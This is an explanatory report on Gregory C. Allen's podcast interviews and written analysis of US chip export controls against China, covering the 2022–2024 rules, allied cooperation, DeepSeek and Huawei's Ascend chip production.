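# Gregory C. Allen's podcast interviews on chip export controls, China and military AI

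## Who Gregory C. Allen is and where he has been interviewed

Gregory C. Allen is a US policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and defense technology. He helped run strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He then spent about four years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he became a prominent commentator on American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. Since 2026 he has headed his own firm, Decision Tree Research. He is a frequent podcast guest, especially on *Stratechery*, Ben Thompson's subscription newsletter and podcast on the technology business, and *ChinaTalk*, Jordan Schneider's podcast and newsletter on China and technology.

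### Career

Allen has a bachelor's degree in political science from Washington University in St. Louis and a joint degree in public policy and business from Harvard. Before entering government, he headed market analysis and competitive strategy at the space company Blue Origin, according to CSIS (2022). According to a biography that GovExec hosts, he had also worked at the consulting firm Avascent and written or co-written seven reports on AI and national security for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

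The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the armed forces' use of AI. Allen was its chief of strategy and communications, responsible for relations with industry, universities, Congress and the press. He later became director of strategy and policy, overseeing the Defense Department's AI strategy, working on rules for AI governance and ethics, and meeting officials and military officers from Europe and the Indo-Pacific, including China. The Org's *Gregory Allen*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists his service at JAIC as February 2019 to April 2022. The directory is a shaky source, since it lists him as leaving the directorship of a CSIS center in the same month CSIS founded it, but April 2022 matches when he moved to CSIS.

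These biographies describe Allen as a strategist and a diplomat. In December 2026, NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026) instead introduced him as someone "who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon". The official accounts of his job don't mention building weapons.

CSIS announced on April 14, 2022, that Allen had joined as director of its AI Governance Project. On April 3, 2023, it opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with a $5 million commitment from one of its trustees, the software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, and CSIS (2023) named Allen as the center's director. By the end of that year, The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023), a print interview, ranked him among the most influential Washington analysts of the chip controls. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*,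 a speaker biography for a 2026 chip industry event, cites two of his CSIS reports, from 2022 and 2024, and quotes *The Economist* placing them "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". Speaker biographies tend to be flattering, but this one agrees with The Wire China's description, and both present Allen as a participant in the policy debate as well as an observer.

Allen left CSIS in the spring of 2026, by which time his title had changed from director to senior adviser. The exact day is not public. The last episode under his name on the CSIS page for *The AI Policy Podcast* is "The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast", a conversation with Aalok Mehta dated April 16, 2026. CSIS now lists him as a "Former Senior Adviser" on its page for Allen and Mande's *How to Build a Career in AI Policy*. His new weekly show is *The AI Power Podcast*, whose trailer introduces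 him as the founder of Decision Tree Research.

### Guest appearances

Allen's earliest known podcast interview, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), predates his Pentagon job. He discussed a report on that subject with the host, Neal Urwitz. He also joined the journalist Gayle Tzemach Lemmon and Ryan Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, for an undated episode about autonomous machines in urban combat on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

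Allen appeared on *ChinaTalk* on September 23, 2022, two weeks before the first sweeping chip controls, to discuss China's military AI. *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (Schneider, 2022) listed the war in Ukraine, China's AI strategy up to 2030 and the mixing of commercial and military technology as topics. A crossover between *ChinaTalk* and Eric Lofgren's defense procurement podcast followed in October, titled *Military uses of AI/ML in China and the United States* (Acquisition Talk, 2022). The two episodes' topics overlap so closely that they are probably one recording released twice. Lofgren also pointed his readers to an earlier appearance on a show he called "the Change Log", but gave no date or subject.

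Thompson has interviewed Allen six times, more than anyone else has. The first interview, on the past, present and future of what Stratechery calls the China chip ban, probably dates from December 2022, since the site lists it just after articles on the chipmaker TSMC's plans for Arizona. Thompson's index page *SMIC*, which collects his writing on China's leading chipmaker, gives exact dates for three more interviews on the same policy. Another, on reforming American defense, is listed among articles from about September 2024 in Stratechery's *United States* index. The sixth, Stratechery's *An Interview with Gregory Allen About Anthropic and the U.S. Government* (2026), covered the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Thompson's colleague Andrew Sharp called it "the best treatment of the issues that I've seen anywhere" in *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* (Sharp and Thompson, 2026).

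Allen appeared with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, on ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Controls Misfire?* (2024). The 90-minute episode came out on December 3, according to its listing.

Allen has also given interviews on radio and at live events. Steve Inskeep spoke to him about the chip race for NPR (2024), and the research organization FAR.AI posted a conversation with him on military AI, *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen* (Allen, 2025). The most recent, the NPR interview of December 2026, came weeks after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in a scandal over China's evasion of the controls, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* examined.

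| Date | Show | Host | Subject | Openly available text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20, 2017 | CNAS podcast | Neal Urwitz | AI and national security | One-line summary |
| No date | a16z Podcast | Hanne Winarsky | Autonomous technology in combat | Summary |
| September 23, 2022 | *ChinaTalk* | Schneider | China's military AI | Summary |
| October 2022 | Acquisition Talk, with *ChinaTalk* | Eric Lofgren, Jordan Schneider | Military AI in China and the US | Summary with quotations |
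| About December 2022 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | History and future of the chip controls | One-line summary |
| May 4, 2023 | *Stratechery* | Thompson | Japan and the Netherlands join the controls; China's response | One-line summary |
| October 26, 2023 | *Stratechery* | Thompson | The first update of the controls | One-line summary |
| May 31, 2024 | NPR | Steve Inskeep | The chip race with China | Transcript |
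| About September 2024 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | Transforming US defense | One-line summary |
| December 3, 2024 | ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | The December 2024 controls | Transcript in two parts |
| December 12, 2024 | *Stratechery* | Thompson | The state of the chip controls | One-line summary |
| February 8, 2025 | FAR.AI, fireside chat | Not named | Military AI | Summary |
| March 5, 2026 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | Anthropic and the US government | Short summary |
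| December 2, 2026 | NPR, *Morning Edition* | Michel Martin | Nvidia chips and China's military | One-line summary |

How confidently a view can be attributed to Allen depends on whether the last column lists a transcript or a summary. A transcript records his argument and the objections he met, but a summary establishes only the date and subject, because the opinions in it may not be his. For example, Stratechery describes the December 12, 2024 interview as explaining why the United States must accept that it "already declared silicon war", which could be Allen's conclusion or Thompson's.

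The *ChinaTalk* transcript from the same month is much fuller, but the speakers recorded the conversation on the day the government released more than 200 pages of rules. Schneider warned listeners that their takes were "inevitably provisional".

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, republishes *ChinaTalk*, including the September 2022 and December 2024 episodes. It calls Schneider a contributor but "exercises no editorial control over this podcast", according to a notice on its *ChinaTalk* page. Lawfare's entry for the December 2024 episode lists Schneider as host and uses the same description as his own site.

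There is no known interview of Allen by Lawfare's own hosts, who have discussed export controls with other guests. David Priess spoke with Martijn Rasser of CNAS in October 2022 (Patja, Priess and Rasser, 2022, *The US, China, and Semiconductors*), and the guests in August 2025 were Janet Egan, Sam Levy and Peter Harrell (CNAS, 2025, *Export Controls*).

### The chip controls under discussion

Most of the interviews since late 2022 concern US export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. On October 7, 2022, BIS issued rules that barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to anyone in China. Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular companies, such as the telecommunications and phone maker Huawei. The new rules also restricted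 the machines that make advanced chips and limited how "U.S. persons" could support or service advanced chip factories in China, as the International Center for Law & Economics explains. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers, including the H800.

Chips and chipmaking equipment fall under separate controls because a gap in either control could undermine the other. In the transcript Schneider published as *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Allen said, "There's no strategic value in restricting chip sales if China can produce them domestically." A ban on chips has an effect as soon as existing stocks run down, but a ban on machines has to come early because a factory buys its equipment before it makes chips. Patel gave the example of TSMC, which was to spend most of its 2025 equipment budget on a process whose chips would not appear until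 2026.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* uses the same division. The December 2024 package extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and separately added machines to the restricted list. Both are countrywide controls, which apply whoever the buyer is. The rules also include end-use controls, which ban a sale only if the buyer will use the item for a forbidden purpose, such as making advanced chips.

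What counts as "advanced" depends largely on the node, the generation of a manufacturing process. Engineers name nodes in nanometers, and a smaller number means a more advanced process that packs more transistors into the same area. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* explained that SMIC, China's leading maker of processor chips, labels its generations N, N+1 and N+2, which correspond roughly to 14, 10 and 7 nanometers. SMIC used N+2 to make the processor in the phone that Huawei released in 2023, which surprised many in Washington.

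Node names are loosely defined, so companies can evade a legal threshold that relies on them. The 2022 rules set a limit of 18 nanometers for one kind of memory chip. According to Patel, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had a 17-nanometer process, which the rules restricted, and relabeled it 18.5. The December 2024 rules therefore added physical measurements, including the size of the memory cell.

The export controls rely largely on two legal instruments. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive US goods only under a license. Huawei and SMIC are both on it. BIS reviews license applications for some listed organizations with a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them. In the December 2024 episode, Allen explained that when a Chinese company's lawyer swears to BIS that the company makes no advanced chips, the license reviewer can disregard the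 oath if the company is on the list. Listing a company also shows the Dutch and Japanese governments that the US government is worried about that customer. Those governments have less capacity to check how a buyer uses a machine.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Allen explained it to Schneider's listeners as a series of expansions, in "simplified legalese". In its basic form, the rule stops a German buyer from repainting an American missile and reselling it to Russia. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied the rule to chips that TSMC made in Taiwan with American machines, which cut Huawei off from advanced smartphone processors. The day before the October 2022 controls came out, Rasser discussed on Lawfare's podcast how the rule would next be used to stop companies anywhere from selling certain advanced computing chips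 to Chinese buyers without a US license.

The version of December 2, 2024 extends to chipmaking equipment that contains any chip made with US machines. Allen reads this as covering practically all such equipment in the world, including China's own. The Netherlands is especially important because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The rule exempts equipment shipped from the Netherlands or Japan because those governments had adopted their own controls. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from, not who made it. For example, the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron can ship from Japan under Japanese law, but a machine it sends to China from Malaysia falls under the American rule.

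## Why he backed the chip controls and faulted how they were carried out

Allen supported the aim of the October 2022 controls, and most of his criticism concerns their timing, drafting and enforcement. His first Stratechery interview about them came out on December 15, 2022, according to Thompson's index page *ASML*. The summary there also lists the history of US-China relations and the reasons chipmaking spread abroad as topics. Two more interviews followed in May and October 2023. Stratechery sells the interviews by subscription, and the fullest free account of Allen's views from that time is a print interview that The Wire China published on December 10, 2023.

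### The purpose of the controls and the Huawei phone

Allen told The Wire China that the 2022 controls affected only about one percent of world chip sales, but he called them a reversal of decades of policy. Earlier governments had tried to slow China's technological progress, whereas the new rules were meant to degrade its existing factories by cutting off spare parts for their machines. The rules also capped the AI chips sold to China at roughly the state of the art of early 2020. Allen stressed that in his first analysis of the policy he had written of choking off China's access to the future of AI, not of crushing Chinese AI at once.

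Allen offered two explanations for why the government tightened the rules in October 2023. The original controls may have been poorly suited to their goal, or ChatGPT's success may have persuaded officials that they had less time than they thought. Thompson's summary of his interview with Allen that month also attributes the change in officials' thinking to China's response and to AI.

As part of China's response to the controls, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Allen called this "a deliberate slap in the face" to her. The chip itself surprised him less, because SMIC had been able to make 7-nanometer chips by July 2022, on machines it installed before the controls. It worried him that SMIC had kept the factory running, and even made technical progress, without American parts and maintenance.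 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, still expected the lack of parts to force SMIC to shut down or cut output sharply. Allen thought that could happen only if South Korea, an important source of parts, joined the controls and distributors stopped diverting parts. Spare parts are much harder to track than huge machines, which sellers can easily trace to a factory.

Others interpreted the phone differently. Thompson wrote that September that the chip should surprise nobody and that the United States should not overreact. According to Zhang and Schneider's (2023) summary of a *ChinaTalk* episode, Patel and the chip analyst Doug O'Laughlin discussed why the chip was so impressive and why moving from phone chips to AI chips might be easier than policymakers assumed. Allen's later written assessment for CSIS falls between these views. He concluded that the controls had failed to stop SMIC's advanced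 production but had limited it to the low tens of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands SMIC had once expected.

The need for allies was already central to his argument in 2023. Critics accused the Commerce Department of granting too many licenses to sell equipment to China. Allen agreed that it had been permissive but doubted that strictness alone would have worked, since Japanese or Dutch companies could have sold similar machines. The US government had consulted its allies and then acted without them. Allen and Benson (2023) called this "a major diplomatic gamble" in the CSIS report *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023. Allen thought the October 2023 update important partly because it effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older lithography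 tools that SMIC relies on. Machines already in place would keep working, but SMIC would find it harder to multiply its output.

### What changed in December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the government published its next major package of controls. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, plus 140 additions to the Entity List. Raimondo said no administration had been tougher. Allen divided the package into three parts on *ChinaTalk* with Patel.

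The first was high-bandwidth memory. Patel said it accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing a chip such as Nvidia's H100. The United States had restricted AI processors for two years while Korean companies kept selling this memory to China. According to Patel, China bought about 30% of Samsung's output, and Huawei used much of it in its Ascend AI chips. Allen wrote for CSIS that the new countrywide ban applies to memory that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package. Chinese customers can still buy HBM2, a generation from 2016, if they buy it directly from the maker and do not put it in AI chips. Allen compared this with the earlier policy on processors, under which China could still buy weaker versions.

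Some of the rules gave companies until December 31 to comply. Schneider predicted that planes full of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay, arguing that Nvidia had other customers waiting when the government stopped it from selling AI chips to China, but Samsung was selling Chinese buyers older memory that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted.

The second part widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover almost any chipmaking machine with a chip inside. The rule applies to the most advanced machines whenever they are going to China, and to a much longer list of machines when the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List. In his CSIS report, Allen wrote that the government did not expect Chinese toolmakers to obey. The rule matters for American and allied companies, which risk heavy penalties. American toolmakers had expanded production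 in Malaysia and Singapore, and until the new rule they could argue that a machine built there contained too little American content for the controls to apply.

Patel named two ways around the rule. Japan and the Netherlands would probably take months to adopt matching rules, as they had after 2022. The rule also seemed to cover whole machines but not the subsystems inside them, so American suppliers such as Ultra Clean and MKS Instruments could still sell to Chinese toolmakers that were not on the Entity List. Allen replied that the list now included many more of the toolmakers and major component producers.

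These listings were the third part. Allen described many of the added companies as fronts for Huawei or SMIC that earlier updates had missed. Selling equipment for advanced chip production in China was already illegal under the end-use controls, so he took the government's need to also name the buyers as an admission that those controls had not worked.

In Schneider's transcript, Allen called the rules "a mixed picture" overall. He thought they were "undeniably stronger" than the 2023 update but came late and had major gaps. Schneider gave them a C+ at best.

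### One update a year

Allen blamed the delay on the number of parties that had to agree. The talks involved five parts of the US government, American industry and foreign governments, above all those of Japan and the Netherlands. The result was more than 200 pages of rules that everyone could accept, with about a year between updates. Meanwhile, Chinese customers and their suppliers were constantly looking for loopholes.

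Allen's CSIS report gives an example of the harm caused by the delay. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the next controls would probably cover high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had begun stockpiling the memory on a massive scale by early August, four months before the rule appeared.

Equipment makers had seen the same behavior on a larger scale. Patel said China's share of sales at the major toolmakers rose from around 30% to the high forties after October 2022, with a peak of 49% at some companies. Allen estimated Chinese factories had bought three to five years' worth of equipment. ASML had reported that its Chinese customers could barely install machines as fast as they acquired them, and Allen thought the purchases in the peak quarter were meant for 2025 to 2027. A year earlier, he had told The Wire China that several companies privately called these orders "non-market demand".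 He argued then that toolmakers and Nvidia could not blame the controls for all the revenue they would later lose, because their Chinese customers had bought early.

He therefore told Schneider that he expected Chinese demand for equipment to fall "in the next year or two, regardless of export controls". Patel was doubtful. After earlier rounds of restrictions, China's share of sales had stayed high for longer than people expected, because its government kept funding purchases for strategic reasons even when three years' supply should have been enough.

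Company figures now allow a test. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the Dutch company ASML up to 2025. 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the *South China Morning Post*, adds 2026. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) gives the figures for Lam Research, an American toolmaker.

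| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | First half of 2024 | 49% |
| ASML | 2024 | 41% |
| ASML | 2025 | 33% |
| ASML | Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |
| ASML | Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |
| ASML | 2026, company forecast | About 20% |
| Lam Research | Quarter to September 2025 | 43% |
| Lam Research | Quarter to June 2026 | 26% |
| Lam Research | Quarter to September 2026 | 35% |

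Allen was right about the direction, and the drop came within the time he gave, but it is smaller than the ASML percentages suggest. ASML expects its total sales to grow by 36% in 2026, mostly because of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which it is not allowed to sell to China. That growth shrinks China's share even if Chinese customers spend as much as before. If the 33% and 20% are both shares of total sales, Chinese spending at ASML will fall by about 18% in 2026.

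The cause is also uncertain. Lam says license rules have already cut its revenue from China, whereas Allen predicted a fall even without new rules. Chinese factories are also buying more from Chinese toolmakers, which took about 23% of spending on new machines, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper.

The second half of 2026 looks more like what Patel expected. ASML's equipment sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters, and Lam's share recovered to above the 30% or so that Patel gave as normal before the controls. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects construction of new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. A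 recovery in 2026 is earlier than would be expected if Chinese factories had already bought enough machines to last through 2027.

### CXMT and the burden of proof

Allen was most puzzled that CXMT was not on the Entity List. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the memory used to build high-bandwidth memory. It was also the largest Chinese buyer of chipmaking equipment, Patel said, and its researchers had presented work at an American conference that openly crossed the limits in the 2022 rules. "It's baffling," Allen said. The US government was barring China from buying foreign high-bandwidth memory while sparing the company best placed to make it there.

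In his later CSIS report, Allen concluded that CXMT had not been listed because equipment makers found its orders too attractive to give up. The company's capacity had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. He also cited an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued against listing it. He was just as critical of a new license exception that lets XMC, Huawei's main partner for making high-bandwidth memory, keep buying some equipment although it is on the list. He argued that XMC could buy machines for older chips and convert them later, by which time enforcement would be too late.

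Many Huawei factories were also missing from the list. A US official would tell the *Financial Times* only that the controls focused on advanced chip production, and a person familiar with the matter said some of the plants were not yet operating. Patel objected that by the time a plant makes advanced chips, it already has most of its machines.

Allen saw a deeper disagreement about what export controls are for. BIS treated Huawei's factories as law enforcement treats an accused spy, who is innocent until a court finds otherwise. Allen wanted it to apply the standard of counterintelligence, where a person can lose a security clearance on suspicion alone because the damage is done by the time there is proof. He reasoned similarly in May 2024, when he told NPR that a Chinese entrepreneur designing AI chips for self-driving cars was right to worry about the Entity List, since chips like his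 could soon end up in an autonomous tank. The counterintelligence standard would catch some companies that never make anything forbidden. Allen granted that BIS had both good and bad reasons for its caution, and he did not say how much suspicion should be enough.

Schneider doubted that the government could meet even the law enforcement standard, since it had taken a teardown by the research firm TechInsights to reveal that TSMC had been making chips for Huawei. Allen replied that US intelligence agencies could find such things and that the question was "whether they're even trying". He pointed to declassified CIA documents from the 1970s and 1980s showing that the agency had helped extensively with export controls, and asked why nobody had warned Raimondo about the Huawei phone. This is weak evidence that the agencies weren't trying, since outsiders seldom learn what they know or whom they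 tell.

The Cold War is also a mixed precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Western export control system CoCom, concludes that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, though the CIA's work in support of the controls may have been as impressive as Allen said.

### The house in the middle of the street

In the second half of the episode, which ChinaTalk published separately, Allen compared the choice of export policy to that of a couple who agree on a neighborhood but not on which side of the street to build their house. The dumbest thing they could do, he said, is compromise and build it in the middle of the street. There are consistent arguments for selling China almost everything and for selling it almost nothing, but it is a mistake to announce that you intend to hold China back and then leave it the means to prepare.

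He had made the same case in December 2023, when he told The Wire China that a half-measure was "the worst of all possible worlds". Selling freely brings American companies revenue to spend on staying ahead, while selling very little denies China the tools it needs to replace American suppliers. A half-measure gives China a reason to replace them but still lets it buy the equipment to do so. He thought the first Trump administration's measures were especially prone to this problem. By 2019 the Chinese flash memory maker YMTC already had 800 people working full time on removing American technology from its supply chain.

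That figure also supports his view that selling freely would not have stopped China from building its own industry. He cited solar panels and electric cars, which China came to dominate without such restrictions. Patel added that the Chinese toolmaker Naura had already earned hundreds of millions in revenue before October 2022, while Chinese factories could still buy from its American rivals. Fouquet takes the opposite view. He told investors in October 2026 that Chinese customers have little incentive to develop substitutes as long as they can buy from ASML, according to 蕃新聞. His company profits from those sales, but he may still be right about individual chipmakers, which generally prefer proven machines. Allen was talking about the Chinese government, which he expected to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States offered.

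Allen told Schneider that the country had committed itself to export controls and now had to make them work, which fits the "silicon war" line in Stratechery's summary of its December 2024 interview.

His remedy was countrywide controls, which he called "unambiguously most effective" of everything the government had tried. Under these, sellers do not have to find out what a Chinese customer plans to do, and companies and allies do not have to interpret 200 pages of conditions. Schneider proposed going much further, with five-page directives, a ban on a broad class of chipmaking equipment and an end to servicing. Allen praised the simplicity but did not endorse that ban. Many machines can make both old and advanced chips, so a countrywide ban on them would also end much of the trade in equipment for older chips. The government had protected that trade to limit the cost to American industry.

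### Allies and the breadth of the controls

Allen and Schneider disagreed most clearly about allies. Schneider argued that the United States did not legally need Japanese and Dutch consent, because it could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any company that uses American technology and threaten it with billions in fines or removal from American stock exchanges. He said chipmaking machines were too complex for any company to design the American parts out. He blamed the Biden administration's attachment to cooperation for the long negotiations and the complicated rules they produced.

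Allen held that the controls must be multilateral, or other countries would fill the gap the United States left. He did not dispute the rule's legal reach, and he described the December version as an extraordinary expansion of American authority. He and Schneider therefore differed partly over method. Schneider would use the rule to override allies, while Allen saw value in exempting countries that adopt their own controls. In his CSIS report, he notes that the exemption also gave South Korea a reason to join. The unconfirmed report about CXMT illustrates the risk in Schneider's approach, since Allen thought Japan might have kept approving sales even if the United States had listed the company.

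The same concern came up when they discussed tariffs. Allen speculated that Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, might tax the Chinese chips inside imported products, which could leave China's new factories without customers. Patel pointed out that the United States makes up only 30 to 40% of the market for most electronics. Allen agreed that Europe and Japan would have to take part.

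Patel complained that the controls were too narrow. He compared them to taking a few pieces out of a child's jigsaw puzzle. The child still finishes the puzzle, but couldn't if half the pieces were gone. After the 2022 rules restricted one kind of etching machine for flash memory, YMTC could compare American machines it had bought in advance with new Chinese ones side by side, and it was now close to a domestic substitute. Patel wanted a "shotgun" instead of a scalpel, so that Chinese engineers would have to solve ten problems at once. He would restrict components first, such as lenses from the German company Zeiss, and then whole machines. He made an exception for South Korea, because its chipmakers have large factories in China and he thought the United States needed its cooperation.

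Allen agreed with the diagnosis and added that the government was removing the pieces one at a time, which gave China time to stockpile. But he put more weight on speed, and said that "faster and good enough" almost always beats "slower and theoretically perfect". A longer list of banned technologies could slow the controls down. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's list grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. A shotgun approach would risk the same problems with the allies whose cooperation Allen considered essential.

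## What he concluded from DeepSeek and Huawei's AI chips

Allen set out his views on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek mostly in written work and on CSIS's own podcast. He is not known to have given a guest interview about DeepSeek, Huawei's AI chips or the decisions to restrict and then allow sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. The closest is the NPR interview of December 2026 on Nvidia chips and China's military, but the published summary of that interview is one line long. *ChinaTalk*, where he had criticized the December 2024 rules, had other guests on these subjects. The investor Kevin Xu appeared in the episode *DeepSeek*, and the researcher Lennart Heim explained the H20 in *EMERGENCY POD*. The best dated statements of Allen's position are therefore a CSIS report from March 2025 and his testimony to Congress.

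### Whether DeepSeek showed that the controls had failed

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Within a week its app topped the US iPhone download chart, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed and that a leading AI model no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips. Allen responded on March 7 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He saw some merit in the claim about the controls but thought the claim about chips was wrong.

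He conceded a failure in the October 2022 rules. They set limits on a chip's processing power and on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A chip that exceeded only one limit stayed legal, and officials expected Nvidia to need years to design one. But Nvidia already builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on its A100 to slow the interconnect, left the processing power unchanged and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that year, including some chips that few customers used for AI.

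DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s for 2,788,000 chip-hours, which costs about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Allen pointed out that this covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. He thought DeepSeek had probably told the truth about the H800s because many of its techniques, as Thompson had noticed, suit chips with a slow interconnect. The company may have had banned chips as well. Allen cited a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H100s and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

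Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the controls had spurred Chinese innovation by making chips scarce. Allen accepted that the H800's limits had steered DeepSeek's research, but said every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency because it saves money. He said Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it sold to China would otherwise have gone to a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States. He also thought that without the controls, China might already lead the world in AI.

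Nobody can test that last claim. Comments by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, are better evidence, since he had no reason to make US policy look good. He said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen also inferred a shortage from the fact that DeepSeek stopped accepting new users after R1's release, though the company blamed cyberattacks.

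Allen expected American companies to gain more from DeepSeek's methods than Chinese ones, because they could apply the published techniques to far more chips. He argued that the controls would matter most in the future, as companies increased their computing power tenfold and then a hundredfold. Even so, he considered it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee on April 8, Allen (2025) called the company's success a "wakeup call" but said the media coverage was out of proportion to its technical achievements. He was more worried that China would learn to make its own AI chips in large numbers.

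### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei was a serious competitor before the controls reached it. It launched the Ascend 910, a 7-nanometer AI chip made by TSMC, in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometer AI chip until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, Allen told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 in his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. SMIC became the main alternative that Chinese law allowed, although making these chips with American machines breaks US rules. By early 2025 Huawei's main AI chips were the Ascend 910B and the 910C, which combines two 910B dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer.

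In the March 2025 report, Allen estimated SMIC's output from the size of the die. A 910B die covers 665.61 square millimeters. A 300-millimeter wafer has the area of 106 dies, but only about 80 fit because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. A source told Allen that the yield was about 20%, or roughly 16 dies per wafer that worked at full performance. Some of the rest worked at reduced performance, but Huawei had little demand for them. Defects fall at random across the wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one and have lower yields. SMIC's yield on Huawei's smaller phone processors was 50 to 70%.

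The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had reached about 40%. At that yield, each wafer would provide 32 fully working dies, and SMIC would double its output without processing more wafers. Allen's industry sources insisted that the yield was still 20%. He suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked only at reduced performance.

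SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and wanted to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. The table applies Allen's figures to both volumes as if every wafer were used for Ascend chips, which he thought unlikely because Huawei also needed chips for phones, laptops and telecommunications equipment. The last column is based on two dies per 910C and the assumption that 75% of the chips survive packaging, the step that joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory.

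| Wafers a month | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies a month | Finished 910C chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 16 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| 20,000 | 40% | 32 | 640,000 | 240,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 16 | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 32 | 1,600,000 | 600,000 |

SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines to expand but too few American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Allen's sources said it acquired unused ones from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had bought theirs legally after telling American suppliers that they would make only older chips. The transfer shows why Allen preferred countrywide controls, which do not depend on a buyer's promises. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* later conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month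 at the end of 2025, close to the target Allen had reported.

Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, in violation of US controls. Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. At 20% yield, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make as many good dies, more than six months of its entire 7-nanometer production at the time.

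SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* had earlier described Huawei obtaining thousands of wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese chip designers, a low volume compared with SMIC's production. That breach was smaller than the one Allen described, because his 2 million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers even if every die worked. Allen's figure comes from unnamed officials, and he added "if true" when he calculated what Huawei could build with the dies.

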